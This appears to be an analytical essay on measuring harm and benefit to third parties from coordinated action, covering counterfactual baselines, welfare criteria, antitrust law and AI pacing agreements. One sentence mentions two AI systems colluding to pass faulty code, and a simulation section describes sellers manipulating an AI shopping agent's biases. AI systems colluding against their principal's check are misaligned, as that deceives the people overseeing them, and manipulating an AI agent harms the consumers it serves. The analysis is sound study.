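Suppose the sellers' common supplier would have limited their sales to 1/2 if they had not agreed to do so themselves. The buyers' welfare would be 0.125 either way, so the agreement is harmless under the counterfactual comparison, even though the sellers raised the price and the supplier did nothing.

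Philosophers call this pre-emption. In Richens and colleagues' example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, but it seems wrong to say that Alice did him no harm. Richens and colleagues solve this by measuring harm along a chosen causal path. They hold Eve's conduct as it actually was, so that she steals nothing, and then imagine that Alice had not stolen either. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft harmed him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reach the same kind of verdict with a definition of causation that allows some facts to be held fixed while others vary. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, offers another way to repair the counterfactual account.

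For the sellers, this means holding the supplier's actual conduct fixed and removing only the agreement. The buyers would then get 0.222, which is 0.097 more than they get with the agreement. A Nash baseline calculated from the actual supply conditions gives this answer without further adjustment.

But holding everyone else's conduct fixed is not always right. Richens and colleagues compare two cases with the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes one dollar from Bob, which prevents another thief from taking two. In the other, somebody shoots a captive who cannot be saved, to spare him death by torture. The thief seems to have harmed Bob, but many people would deny that the shooter harmed the captive. Richens and colleagues conclude that an act's direct harm and its total harm are different quantities, and that the right one to use depends on the question. If sellers ration a medicine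 to keep hoarders from emptying the shelves, the total effect is the fairer measure, because the rationing was meant to prevent hoarding.

Two other objections concern whether there is any fact about what would have happened. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are as chancy as the best theories suggest, the standard approach to counterfactuals makes any event's value for a person extremely indeterminate. Wingårdh, whose argument appears in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), holds that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off.

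These objections are weaker against a baseline that an analyst stipulates. "Buyers get 0.222 at the Nash equilibrium of this model" is a statement about the model, and it is true even if nobody can know how the real sellers would have behaved. But a verdict based on such a baseline is only as reliable as the model.

### The status quo

The status quo is the easiest baseline to observe, since observing it requires only last month's prices, and people have planned around it. It corresponds to the historical view of harm. According to Rabenberg, Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a version of that view in 1990 and rejected it in 2011.

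When the baseline is the status quo, the verdict can depend on events that have nothing to do with the agents. Suppose the sellers compete this year, and next year demand grows by a third, so that the price becomes 4/3 minus the total sold. If they then form a cartel, they sell 1/3 each, as before, and the buyers' surplus is still 0.222. The cartel therefore counts as neutral, even though the buyers' surplus would have been 0.395 if the sellers had kept competing. In a shrinking market, sellers who compete as hard as before appear to harm the buyers.

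The status quo also shifts with every change. With a neutral band of 0.03, the sellers could reduce the buyers' surplus from 0.222 to 0.125 in four equal steps of about 0.024, and each step would count as neutral compared with the surplus just before it. Fixing the reference date prevents this, but someone then has to choose the date.

### The agents' absence

The best-known defence of using absence as the baseline comes from theories of property. John Locke held that people may take unowned things for themselves if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick interpreted this proviso as a ban on making others worse off than they would have been if the thing had stayed unowned. A chemist who makes a new drug from common ingredients and refuses to sell it has not made anyone worse off in this sense. But if every other well in a desert dries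 up, the owner of the remaining one may not charge whatever he likes. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier applied the idea to interaction in general, arguing that nobody may improve their own position through an interaction that leaves another person worse off than they would have been in the first person's absence.

This baseline correctly classifies theft, pollution and extortion as harmful, because the victims would do better if the agents did not exist. It is very lenient towards anyone who sells something useful, because it classifies the duopolists' agreement, and any sale that buyers enter willingly, as beneficial.

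How lenient this comparison is depends on what would happen without the agents. If the sellers manufacture the good, the buyers would get no surplus without them. If the sellers have fenced off a wood where people used to gather mushrooms for free, the buyers would otherwise have a surplus of 0.5, so the agreement harms them by 0.375. If two other firms would have entered the market and competed, the buyers would have had a surplus of 0.222, as at the Nash equilibrium.

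### The best feasible outcome and the problem of omission

One could instead compare third parties' welfare with the most that the agents could have given them. The duopolists have no costs, so they could give the good away, which would bring the buyers 0.5. This baseline is useful for finding missed opportunities, but it is too strict as a test of harm, because no joint action can count as beneficial and any that gives third parties less than the maximum counts as harmful.

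The counterfactual account has the same difficulty with omissions. In the standard example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

Richens and colleagues show that comparing each patient's result with the best possible treatment can wrongly classify a drug as harmful. In their example, half the patients with a disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. By that standard, the first drug is harmful because some patients who die after taking it would have survived on the second, even though nobody who takes the first drug does worse than with no treatment. Richens and colleagues accept that the standard may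 suit a doctor who can tell in advance which drug will work for which patient.

### Defaults and entitlements

The usual answer to the omission problem is to compare what happened with a default, which for Richens and colleagues is a default action. If U(a) is a person's utility under the actual action and U(ā) their utility under the default, the harm is U(ā) − U(a) when that difference is positive, and zero otherwise. The benefit is U(a) − U(ā) when that is positive, and zero otherwise. When chance plays a part, they average over what the default might have led to, given what actually happened. Expected benefit minus expected harm then equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

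With no treatment as the default, both drugs raise survival from 50% to 80%, so they have the same net effect. But the first has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, while the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have lived untreated. The difference w(a) − w0 is 0.3 for both, so an analyst who thinks a loss matters more than an equal gain needs to report benefit and harm separately.

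Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms a person if it leaves them below the default utility and choosing it over some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. They object that with a default action, normal practice can never be harmful. For example, if giving the standard drug is the default, a doctor who gives it does no harm even if the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that someone who asks what the drug did to the patient is taking no treatment as the default. Similarly, in an industry where price-fixing is normal practice, taking what sellers usually do as the default would make the cartel neutral.

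Richens and colleagues object in turn that a default utility lets one person's kindness cancel another person's harm. In their example, Alice steals from Bob, and Eve, out of pity, gives him the same amount. If the default is what Bob had at the start, he ends up no worse off than the default, so the theft counts as harmless. Richens and colleagues also argue that the causal condition classifies too many actions as harmful. In one case, an officer does not swim out to a drowning soldier. The soldier will die either way, because one enemy sniper will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank and another will shoot him if the officer tries a rescue. But the second sniper did not fire, and if one holds that fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition counts the officer's decision as harmful.

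Both sides agree that their definitions do not supply the default. Beckers and colleagues say it often depends on what a person can expect. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season, withholding them harms him. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Reasonable people can disagree about such defaults, and Beckers and colleagues see it as an advantage that their definition shows exactly where the disagreement lies.

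In a market, the equivalent is to set w0 at the welfare third parties are entitled to. This handles omissions well, since nobody is entitled to a gift. But it brings back the question of who has a right to complain, which the welfare test was meant to keep separate. If the law caps the price at 2/5, the buyers are entitled to 0.18, and the sellers' agreement is harmful. If parliament raises the cap to 3/5, the entitlement falls to 0.08, and the same agreement at the same price becomes beneficial.

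### Matching the baseline to the question

*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* (forthcoming in *Noûs*) attributes the problems of the counterfactual account to its use of the same criterion for every act. On the paper's account, situations raise particular questions, and only some alternatives are relevant to them. The choice of baseline should likewise depend on the question. A regulator who wants to know what an agreement cost the buyers needs to compare the outcome with the Nash equilibrium. A town deciding whether to admit a new firm needs to compare the outcomes with and without the firm, and a household planning its budget needs to compare prices with last year's.

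The classes are meant to show how coordination affects third parties, so one-period Nash play is the natural main baseline. It fails when the agents have no reason to compete, as with the two AI systems that pass faulty code. In that case, a better baseline is the result the principal asked for, which is a working check of the code.

Harm and benefit should be measured from the same baseline. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) argue in *Plural harm* that nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall for the same person. If an analyst measured harm from the Nash equilibrium and benefit from no trade, the sellers' agreement would count as both harmful and beneficial overall for the same person.

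### Harm that no member does alone

Suppose two factories each release enough poison to kill all the fish in a river. If either had held back, the fish would still have died, so by the counterfactual test neither factory made the anglers worse off, even though together they destroyed the fishery. Tomlin (2022) describes such cases as overdetermined harm, in which a group of acts appears to harm somebody although no individual act does. Voting also produces such cases, as when five firms vote unanimously to dump waste and no single vote changes the result.

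The duopoly has a similar feature when the baseline is absence. If either seller had stayed away, the other would have been a monopolist, sold 1/2 and left the buyers with 0.125, which is what they get under the agreement. Neither seller's presence therefore makes the buyers worse off, but the two could have given them 0.222 by competing.

Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that it is a mistake to believe that if an act is wrong because of its effects, the only relevant effects are those of that particular act. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, reports Frank Jackson's reply that this belief is a truism as Parfit worded it, and that even when reworded it is not a mistake consequentialists should avoid. Parfit and Jackson disagree about whether an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts.

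Petersson suggests a position between the two. An act can be a cause of harm even if the harm would have happened without it, though people often assume otherwise. For example, someone who shoots a man already dying of poison is a cause of his death, even if the poison would have killed him minutes later. Petersson thinks this causal role could make an act wrong, but that merely belonging to a group that does harm would not be enough.

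A separate problem is identifying which group did the harm. Parfit's answer was the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the victim would not have been harmed. The word "smallest" excludes irrelevant events. Without it, as Carlson and colleagues note, two people who shoot a man would form a harmful group with a blackbird singing nearby. But the condition can also exclude too much. If three people shoot a man and it takes two shots to kill him, each pair is a smallest group, but the three together are not, although all three fired.

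Neil Feit repaired this by adding a rule that harmful groups combine into larger harmful groups. Carlson and colleagues reply with a man who takes two painkillers for a terrible headache. Either pill alone would have cured him, but taking both gives him mild heartburn. If he had skipped either pill, he would still have taken the other and been better off, so each pill is harmful. Feit's rule then makes the pair harmful. But if he had taken neither, he would still have the headache, so by the matching rule for benefit the pair is also beneficial, a contradiction that Carlson and colleagues consider fatal.

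In *Over-determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018), Petersson concludes that we should keep the idea that harm makes somebody worse off and give up the idea of harm by a group of events. One reason to take this seriously is that, when two people shoot the same victim, "if the two shots had not happened" is ambiguous. It could mean that neither person fires and the victim lives, or that only one fires and the victim still dies.

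Classifying joint actions avoids much of this dispute. A joint action includes what every interacting agent does, so the analyst doesn't need to find the smallest group responsible for the harm. The baseline specifies a complete alternative, such as "neither factory releases poison", which makes the comparison unambiguous. The poisoning is harmful compared with that alternative. An analyst who began by looking for individual wrongdoers would find nobody to blame for the dead fish and might conclude that the anglers had lost nothing. Taking two painkillers is beneficial compared with taking none and harmful compared with taking one, and these classifications are consistent as long as the analyst states which comparison is meant.

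Blame depends on facts that w does not measure, including what each agent knew, what else it could have done and whether someone forced it. In Beckers and colleagues' example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver to avoid hitting a stationary car and injuring him more severely. They accept that the car harmed the driver, but say its manufacturer can still argue that the choice was justified. Similarly, in the example where one seller bullied the other into selling less, the buyers lost 0.052 compared with the Nash equilibrium, whether one blames both sellers or only the bully.

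## Choosing a welfare criterion in markets

An analyst who has listed the third parties and fixed a baseline still has to decide how w combines many people's gains and losses into one number. Markets are the easiest place to begin, because prices express most of the effects in money. Economists mainly use four criteria there:

- Consumer surplus counts only the buyers.
- Total surplus counts buyers and sellers, by adding the sellers' profits to consumer surplus.
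- A change passes the Pareto test if somebody gains from it and nobody loses.
- A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay.

If people can transfer money freely, the winners can compensate the losers whenever total gains exceed total losses. In a market that affects only buyers and sellers, the Kaldor–Hicks test therefore gives the same result as comparing total surplus.

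The table applies the criteria to the agreements to sell less, share a warehouse and lower both tolls. (The figures for the sellers, toll owners and neighbours in this section are again derived.)

| Agreement | Consumer surplus | Agents' profits | Total surplus | Pareto test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling less | −7/72, harmful | +2/72 | −5/72, harmful | fails |
| Sharing a warehouse | 0, neutral | +2/72 | +2/72, beneficial | passes |
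| Lowering both tolls | +5/72, beneficial | +2/72 | +7/72, beneficial | passes |

Consumer surplus and total surplus give different results for the warehouse because total surplus includes the agents' own profits. Total surplus shows whether an agreement creates more value than it destroys, which can be true even when everyone outside the agreement is worse off. For example, if the buyers lost 1.00 and the sellers gained 1.01, total surplus would rise. To measure how third parties fared, w has to exclude the agents' profits.

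Many economists still prefer total surplus for competition policy. When a price rises, the people who keep buying lose money to the sellers' shareholders, some of whom are ordinary people saving for a pension. A government that dislikes the new distribution can correct it through taxes, so on this view a competition authority should consider only waste. One reply is that firms propose only agreements they expect to profit from. An authority that checks consumer surplus will therefore approve the proposals that benefit both firms and buyers, while one that checks total surplus will also approve some that make buyers worse off.

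### When coordination cuts costs

In *Economies as an Antitrust Defense*, Oliver Williamson (1968) analysed mergers that let firms raise prices but also lower their costs. He pointed out that the cost saving applies to every unit the firms still sell. If buyers and sellers are counted together, the loss from the higher price comes only from the units the firms stop selling, so a modest saving can outweigh a considerable price rise.

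In the duopoly, suppose each seller has a unit cost of c when it acts alone, and that coordinating reduces this cost to zero. Acting alone, each sells (1 − c)/3, so consumer surplus is 2(1 − c)²/9 and total surplus is 4(1 − c)²/9. Under the agreement, the sellers sell a total of 1/2 at zero cost, so consumer surplus is 0.125 and total surplus is 0.375 for any c.

| Unit cost before the agreement | Price, before and after | Consumer surplus, before and after | Total surplus, before and after |
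|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.367, 0.5 | 0.201, 0.125 | 0.401, 0.375 |
| 0.15 | 0.433, 0.5 | 0.161, 0.125 | 0.321, 0.375 |
| 0.30 | 0.533, 0.5 | 0.109, 0.125 | 0.218, 0.375 |

Total surplus rises once c exceeds about 0.081, but consumer surplus rises only once c exceeds 0.25, because the price falls only above that value. The two criteria therefore give different results when c is between those values.

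At c = 0.15, the sellers save 0.15 on each of the 0.5 units they still sell, for a total of 0.075. They also stop selling 0.067 units that buyers valued at 0.467 on average and that cost 0.15 to make, a loss of 0.021. The net gain is 0.054. Most of the loss occurs because the sellers were already charging well above cost before they coordinated. In Williamson's basic case, competition had kept the price at cost, so the lost sales did even less harm.

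In this example, the sellers' profits rise by 0.089 and the buyers lose 0.036. The agreement passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because the sellers could repay the buyers and keep 0.054, but it fails the Pareto test unless they actually repay them. An analyst who wants a compromise can give each unit of profit a weight between zero and one. The agreement then counts as an improvement if the weight is above about 0.40.

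This analysis assumes that the sellers can cut their costs only by working together. If each could have reached zero cost alone, for instance by buying the same new machine, the agreement should be compared with competition between two zero-cost sellers. That competition would produce a consumer surplus of 0.222 and a total surplus of 0.444, so the agreement would be harmful by either measure.

### When third parties disagree

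Cutting output hurts buyers but helps anyone harmed by production, such as a factory's neighbours. As calculated earlier, the neighbours gain more than the buyers lose when the damage per unit sold, e, exceeds 7/12 (about 0.583). If w is the sum of the two groups' welfare, the agreement is harmful below that value and beneficial above it.

| Damage per unit, e | Buyers | Neighbours | Third parties together | Everyone, including the sellers |
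|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.097 | +0.050 | −0.047 | −0.019 |
| 0.5 | −0.097 | +0.083 | −0.014 | +0.014 |
| 0.8 | −0.097 | +0.133 | +0.036 | +0.064 |

When e is 0.5, the cartel happens to sell the quantity that maximizes total welfare, because the last buyer values the good at 0.5, which equals the harm that unit does to the neighbours. Third parties as a group still lose, because the sellers' gain is larger than the total net gain.

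The agreement fails the Pareto test however much smoke it prevents, because the buyers lose in every row. Breaking up the agreement also fails the test, because the neighbours would then lose. In practice, using the test preserves whichever arrangement is already in place. The case is not undetermined in the sense used so far, because every number is known and better measurement would not change the result. An analyst who uses the Pareto test therefore needs an extra class for mixed effects.

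Buyers' interests may also conflict. Pricing software that tailors prices to narrow groups can lower prices for poorer customers, as Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* notes, while others pay more. A single figure for consumer surplus offsets some buyers' losses with others' gains, even before counting effects on people outside the market.

### Whose benefits count in European law

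Competition law must specify which gains and losses a court may weigh against each other. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must give consumers "a fair share" of the benefit. Its restrictions must be indispensable, and it must not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

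Under the European Commission's 2004 guidelines, a fair share must at least make up for what consumers lose through the restriction. The sellers who cut their costs from 0.15 to zero would fail this test because their buyers end up 0.036 worse off, even though total surplus is higher. Sellers who could have made the saving separately would also fail, because the restriction would not be indispensable. Under the same guidelines, a benefit to consumers in one market cannot normally make up for harm to consumers in another, unless the markets are related and the two groups are substantially the same people.

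Agreements to protect the environment put this rule under strain, because much of what they achieve goes to people who never buy the product. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors address the problem in a chapter on sustainability agreements. They recognise three kinds of benefit to consumers:

- A buyer may get a better product, such as vegetables with less pesticide on them.
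- A buyer may value what the purchase does for others, which the parties can show through evidence of what people are willing to pay.
- Buyers may share in a benefit to society at large, such as cleaner air.

Shared benefits count only if the buyers overlap substantially with the people who benefit and the buyers' share of the benefit outweighs their loss. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of the improvement can count. If an agreement on sustainable cotton saves water where the cotton grows, shoppers who live far away do not share that benefit, and the parties would have to show that these shoppers care enough about the water to pay for saving it.

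In the example with e = 0.8, the neighbours gain 0.133 and the buyers lose 0.097, so the agreement is beneficial if gains and losses are simply added. Under the Commission's approach, the cleaner air would compensate the buyers only if at least 73% of the smoke had been falling on them. A bare agreement to raise prices would still have to meet the other three conditions. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's 2023 guidance is more generous on climate change. Under it, the authority will count the benefits to all UK consumers, whether or not they buy the product, so Britain and the EU can reach opposite verdicts from the same measurements.

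Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* describes a case against carmakers in which no such balancing was necessary. The companies had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The Commission fined them about a billion dollars. The agreement harmed both car buyers, who missed out on cleaner engines, and everyone else, who breathed the exhaust.

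### Gains in another market

American courts are even more reluctant to offset one group's loss with another's gain. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), two banks argued that merging would help them compete with New York banks for large loans. The Supreme Court held that more competition in that market could not justify less competition among Philadelphia banks. If it could, the Court reasoned, every firm in an industry could keep merging until it was as large as the leader.

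That was a merger case, but the Court took a similar view of agreements in *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972). A group of smaller supermarket chains had divided up territories for their shared brand, and said this helped them compete with the big chains. The Court held that private parties may not give up competition in one part of the economy because they think it will promote competition in a more important part. It also doubted that judges could weigh the two against each other. A court following this approach would consider the effects on the duopolists' buyers and leave the effects on the neighbours to environmental law, even if e were 0.8.

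The rule is not absolute. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court considered whether limits on what colleges could offer their athletes made college sport more attractive to viewers. The athletes sold their labour in one market and the viewers watched in another, but the parties had not disputed that a benefit to viewers could count in favour of the limits.

The Court allowed more netting in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) by treating shops and cardholders as part of one market. American Express charged shops higher fees than its rivals did and gave cardholders better rewards. Its contracts forbade shops to steer customers towards cards with lower fees. The Court reasoned, by five votes to four, that a card network sells a single transaction to a shop and a cardholder at once. The plaintiffs therefore had to show harm to the market as a whole, not just higher fees for shops. They could have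 done so by showing, for instance, that the combined price of a transaction had risen above the competitive level or that people were making fewer transactions.

Suppose shops pay 30 cents more per purchase and cardholders get 35 cents more in rewards. The combined price falls by 5 cents, so by that measure the market as a whole is not harmed, although the shops are 30 cents worse off. If the shops then raise their shelf prices, customers who pay cash, who are on neither side of the card network, lose as well. Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, objected that services to shops and services to cardholders do not belong in the same market because they are not substitutes.

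### A platform, its sellers and an AI shopper

Online marketplaces are two-sided as well, and AI programs that shop for people add another participant. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a market in which a platform and its sellers learn to exploit an AI shopper's weaknesses. The collusion is "vertical" because the platform occupies a different position in the supply chain from the sellers and does not compete with them.

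The simulation has six sellers, one platform and one AI agent that buys on behalf of consumers. Product quality runs from 0.90 down to 0.20, and fixed prices run from 0.49 down to 0.32. In each round, the platform decides how much weight to give quality and how much to give sellers' bids for prominence when it ranks products. It also decides who gets an endorsement badge and whether to add a decoy, an option that makes another product look better. Each seller chooses its bid and how aggressively to tune its product description to AI readers.

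The AI agent then picks a product at random, favoring those with higher scores. Being first in the list adds 1.30 to a product's score, while the differences in quality and price amount to only about 0.15. Affonso based these biases on published experiments with language models, but the simulation itself doesn't use one.

The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error which actions earn them most, and they exchange no messages. Affonso says that they do not condition their behaviour on each other's actions, although each sees the recent averages of bids and of description-tuning. Affonso ran each version of the market 100 times for 20,000 rounds and averaged the results over the last 40% of rounds. Consumer surplus is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

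| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality, no bids, plain descriptions) | 0.303 | – |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| The platform and the sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Consumers lose because the agent buys worse products for them. When both sides learn, the worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%. Consumers still do better with the agent than they would by choosing blindly among the six products, which would average 0.135 at the listed prices (derivation).

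Sellers' learning helps consumers when the platform ranks by quality, because better sellers earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions. In a further test, Affonso fixed the platform's ranking rule and let only the sellers learn. Consumer surplus rose by 7% to 9% when quality had at least a third of the weight in the ranking, but fell by 69% when only bids counted. A seller's decision to polish its description therefore cannot be classified on its own as harmful, neutral or beneficial, just as "sell 1/3" could not be in the duopoly.

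Sellers' profits also fall by 21.5%, from 0.326 to 0.256, because they bid against each other for position. Only the platform gains, going from 0 to 0.027. Total surplus falls by 24.6%, from 0.629 to 0.474, so the outcome is harmful under both the consumer surplus and total surplus criteria.

The total loss is 0.155, though its size is less certain than its direction. Affonso reports a deadweight loss of 0.128 after subtracting the platform's gain, which the total already includes. The model also has each winning seller pay twice what the platform receives for its bid, and the other half, about another 0.027, goes to nobody. If somebody would actually receive that money, the loss is smaller. Consumer surplus does not depend on how the model accounts for these payments.

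Affonso calls the outcome collusion, but it would not meet Foxabbott and colleagues' definition if the sellers are the colluders, because the sellers lose. It would probably also count as neutral against a Nash baseline, because by Affonso's account each side profits from exploiting the agent whatever the other does. The 37.1% loss is relative to an honest marketplace, and a buyer may well care more about that comparison.

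The AI agent's biases cause the harm. When Affonso removed them, consumer surplus barely changed, however much the platform and the sellers learned. When consumers ignored the agent half the time and chose the best product themselves, they still lost 15.1%. Affonso's advice for competition policy rests on weaker evidence. Affonso warns that sellers who agreed to bid less fiercely would harm consumers more, but in the runs meant to support this, where sellers used fixed bids, consumers lost 37.4% instead of 37.1%, which is practically the same.

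### Agreements to slow AI development

The conflict between buyers and neighbours has come up among the companies that build the most advanced AI. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the step in his plan that worries competition lawyers, in which companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and limits. For instance, a model that reached a certain dangerous capability would have to pass agreed tests before its developer could take it further. The companies might also limit computing power for training or the use of AI to improve AI.

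Such an agreement has the same structure as the duopolists', and the people who would have used the better models lose. If the agreement works, everyone exposed to the dangers of advanced AI gains, including people who have never used it. They correspond to the neighbours, and the danger each new model adds corresponds to e.

American law gives little weight to benefits to third parties when companies agree to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements without weighing their effects. Even when courts weigh the effects, they may not accept safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument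 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction, but few companies would want to spend years in court testing this.

The design of the agreement also affects its legal risk. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but there is little reason to expect the others to follow. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make the pause more reliable, but they would also prove that the developers had an agreement.

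Some lawyers see a way round the problem. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and so promotes competition. This argument counts a benefit to outsiders as a benefit within the market, so it only covers disasters that would damage the market itself. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies should have talked about developing safety procedures together and presented slower releases as a side effect. That might well help in court, but third parties would wait just as long and be just as safe under either description.

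Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. By October the request had apparently grown. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

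Officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the two together could shield them from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects other views. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, considers existing law sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law already allows it. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the division now, offered to meet any company with a concrete concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement that lets firms share information about cyber threats.

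That precedent covers only part of what Amodei wants. Companies that tell each other about a security flaw can go on competing, and their customers are likely to benefit from the sharing. An agreement on when to release new models makes customers wait, so anyone defending it has to show that other people gain more than the customers lose.

The companies also lack general guidance. The US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, reports that they had published no replacement by July. The courts may address the issue before the agencies do. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow progress.

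Smaller rivals are third parties too. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. In the earlier example with three sellers, the outsider gained when the other two cut their output, and Cohere might likewise gain if its larger competitors slowed down. But it could lose if they also set standards it had to meet, which is Ferguson's concern. An analyst should therefore assess the slowdown and the rules for newcomers separately, even if the companies propose them together.

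*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, shifts the emphasis to legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Felstead notes that a legal duty to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But users would wait as long under a statute as under a private agreement, so the legislature would have to make the same calculation.

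Whether the benefits of a delay exceed its costs depends mostly on how much less likely it makes a disaster, which can't be inferred from market data. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay costs users 100 billion euros and that the disaster would cost the world 10 trillion. The delay breaks even if it makes the disaster one percentage point less likely. If only benefits to users may count, as in the EU's test for shared benefits, and users would bear a quarter of the damage, the delay has to make the disaster four percentage points less likely. People's estimates of AI risk often differ by far more than that, and some people would also refuse to put a price on the lives at stake.

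## Choosing a welfare criterion outside markets

Many joint actions affect outsiders in ways that prices don't reflect. A delivery company that coordinates its vans may delay commuters, and AI agents that help each other with a job may break something a colleague depends on. The test is still whether w(a) is above or below w0, but w has to measure something other than money. The usual substitutes are time or other resources, performance at a task, the welfare of the worst-off, and breaches of a right or permission.

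Time is a good measure of welfare when everyone affected gains or loses the same kind of thing. Minutes are easy to add up, although a minute of an ambulance crew's time then counts the same as a minute of a shopper's. Task performance suits teams with an assigned goal, such as placing patients in hospital beds, because someone has already decided what counts as doing well. An analyst who cares most about the worst-off sets w equal to the welfare of whichever third party fares worst. This makes sense when other people's gains cannot make up for a loss, as when a village loses its drinking water. An analyst using a breach criterion checks only whether the agents did something to a third party that they had no right or permission to do.

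These criteria can classify the same joint action differently. Suppose three neighbours each take 20 minutes to get to work. A company then reroutes its vans, and the trips take 15, 15 and 24 minutes. (This section's figures for vans, drivers and charities are hypothetical.) The change is beneficial by total travel time, which falls from 60 minutes to 54, but harmful by the worst-off criterion, because the longest trip rises from 20 minutes to 24. If the company also sends its vans across the third neighbour's land without asking, it breaches her rights, even if her trip becomes shorter.

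The breach criterion has no beneficial class. A joint action either breaches a right or leaves it intact, and people who leave a right intact, for example by keeping off your land, have not done you a favour. An analyst who also wants to find beneficial joint actions needs another criterion alongside it.

### Coordinated drivers on shared roads

In a congestion game, players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and how well each player does depends on how many others use the same ones. In these games, coordination can save outsiders time or delay them.

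Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city every morning. The main road takes 3 minutes for every 100 vehicles on it, and a bypass always takes 30 minutes. If everyone chooses alone, they all end up on the main road, and the trip takes 30 minutes. Now suppose 400 of the vehicles are one company's vans, and a dispatcher picks the routes that minimise the vans' total travel time. The dispatcher sends 200 vans over the bypass, which cuts the time on the main road to 24 minutes. The vans now take 27 minutes on average, and the 600 other drivers take 24.

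In another town, 1,000 vans can use either a private road or a public one, while 1,000 commuters can use only the public road. Each road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus 1 minute for every 100 vehicles. If the van drivers choose for themselves, they all take the private road, and every trip takes 20 minutes. A dispatcher who minimises the vans' total time moves 250 of them to the public road. The private road then takes 17.5 minutes and the public road 22.5.

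| | Main road and bypass | Private and public road |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' trip, before and after | 30, 24 minutes | 20, 22.5 minutes |
| Vans' average trip, before and after | 30, 27 minutes | 20, 18.75 minutes |
| Everyone's total time, after divided by before | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Effect on outsiders | beneficial | harmful |

The two dispatchers have the same goal, but the roads where vans delay each other differ between the towns. In the town with the bypass, this happens on a road that outsiders also use, so taking some vans off that road helps everyone. In the other town, it happens on the private road, and the dispatcher reduces the delay there by passing some of it on to the commuters. As with the sellers and the toll owners, coordinated agents do less of what hurts each other, and outsiders benefit only if that behavior was hurting them too.

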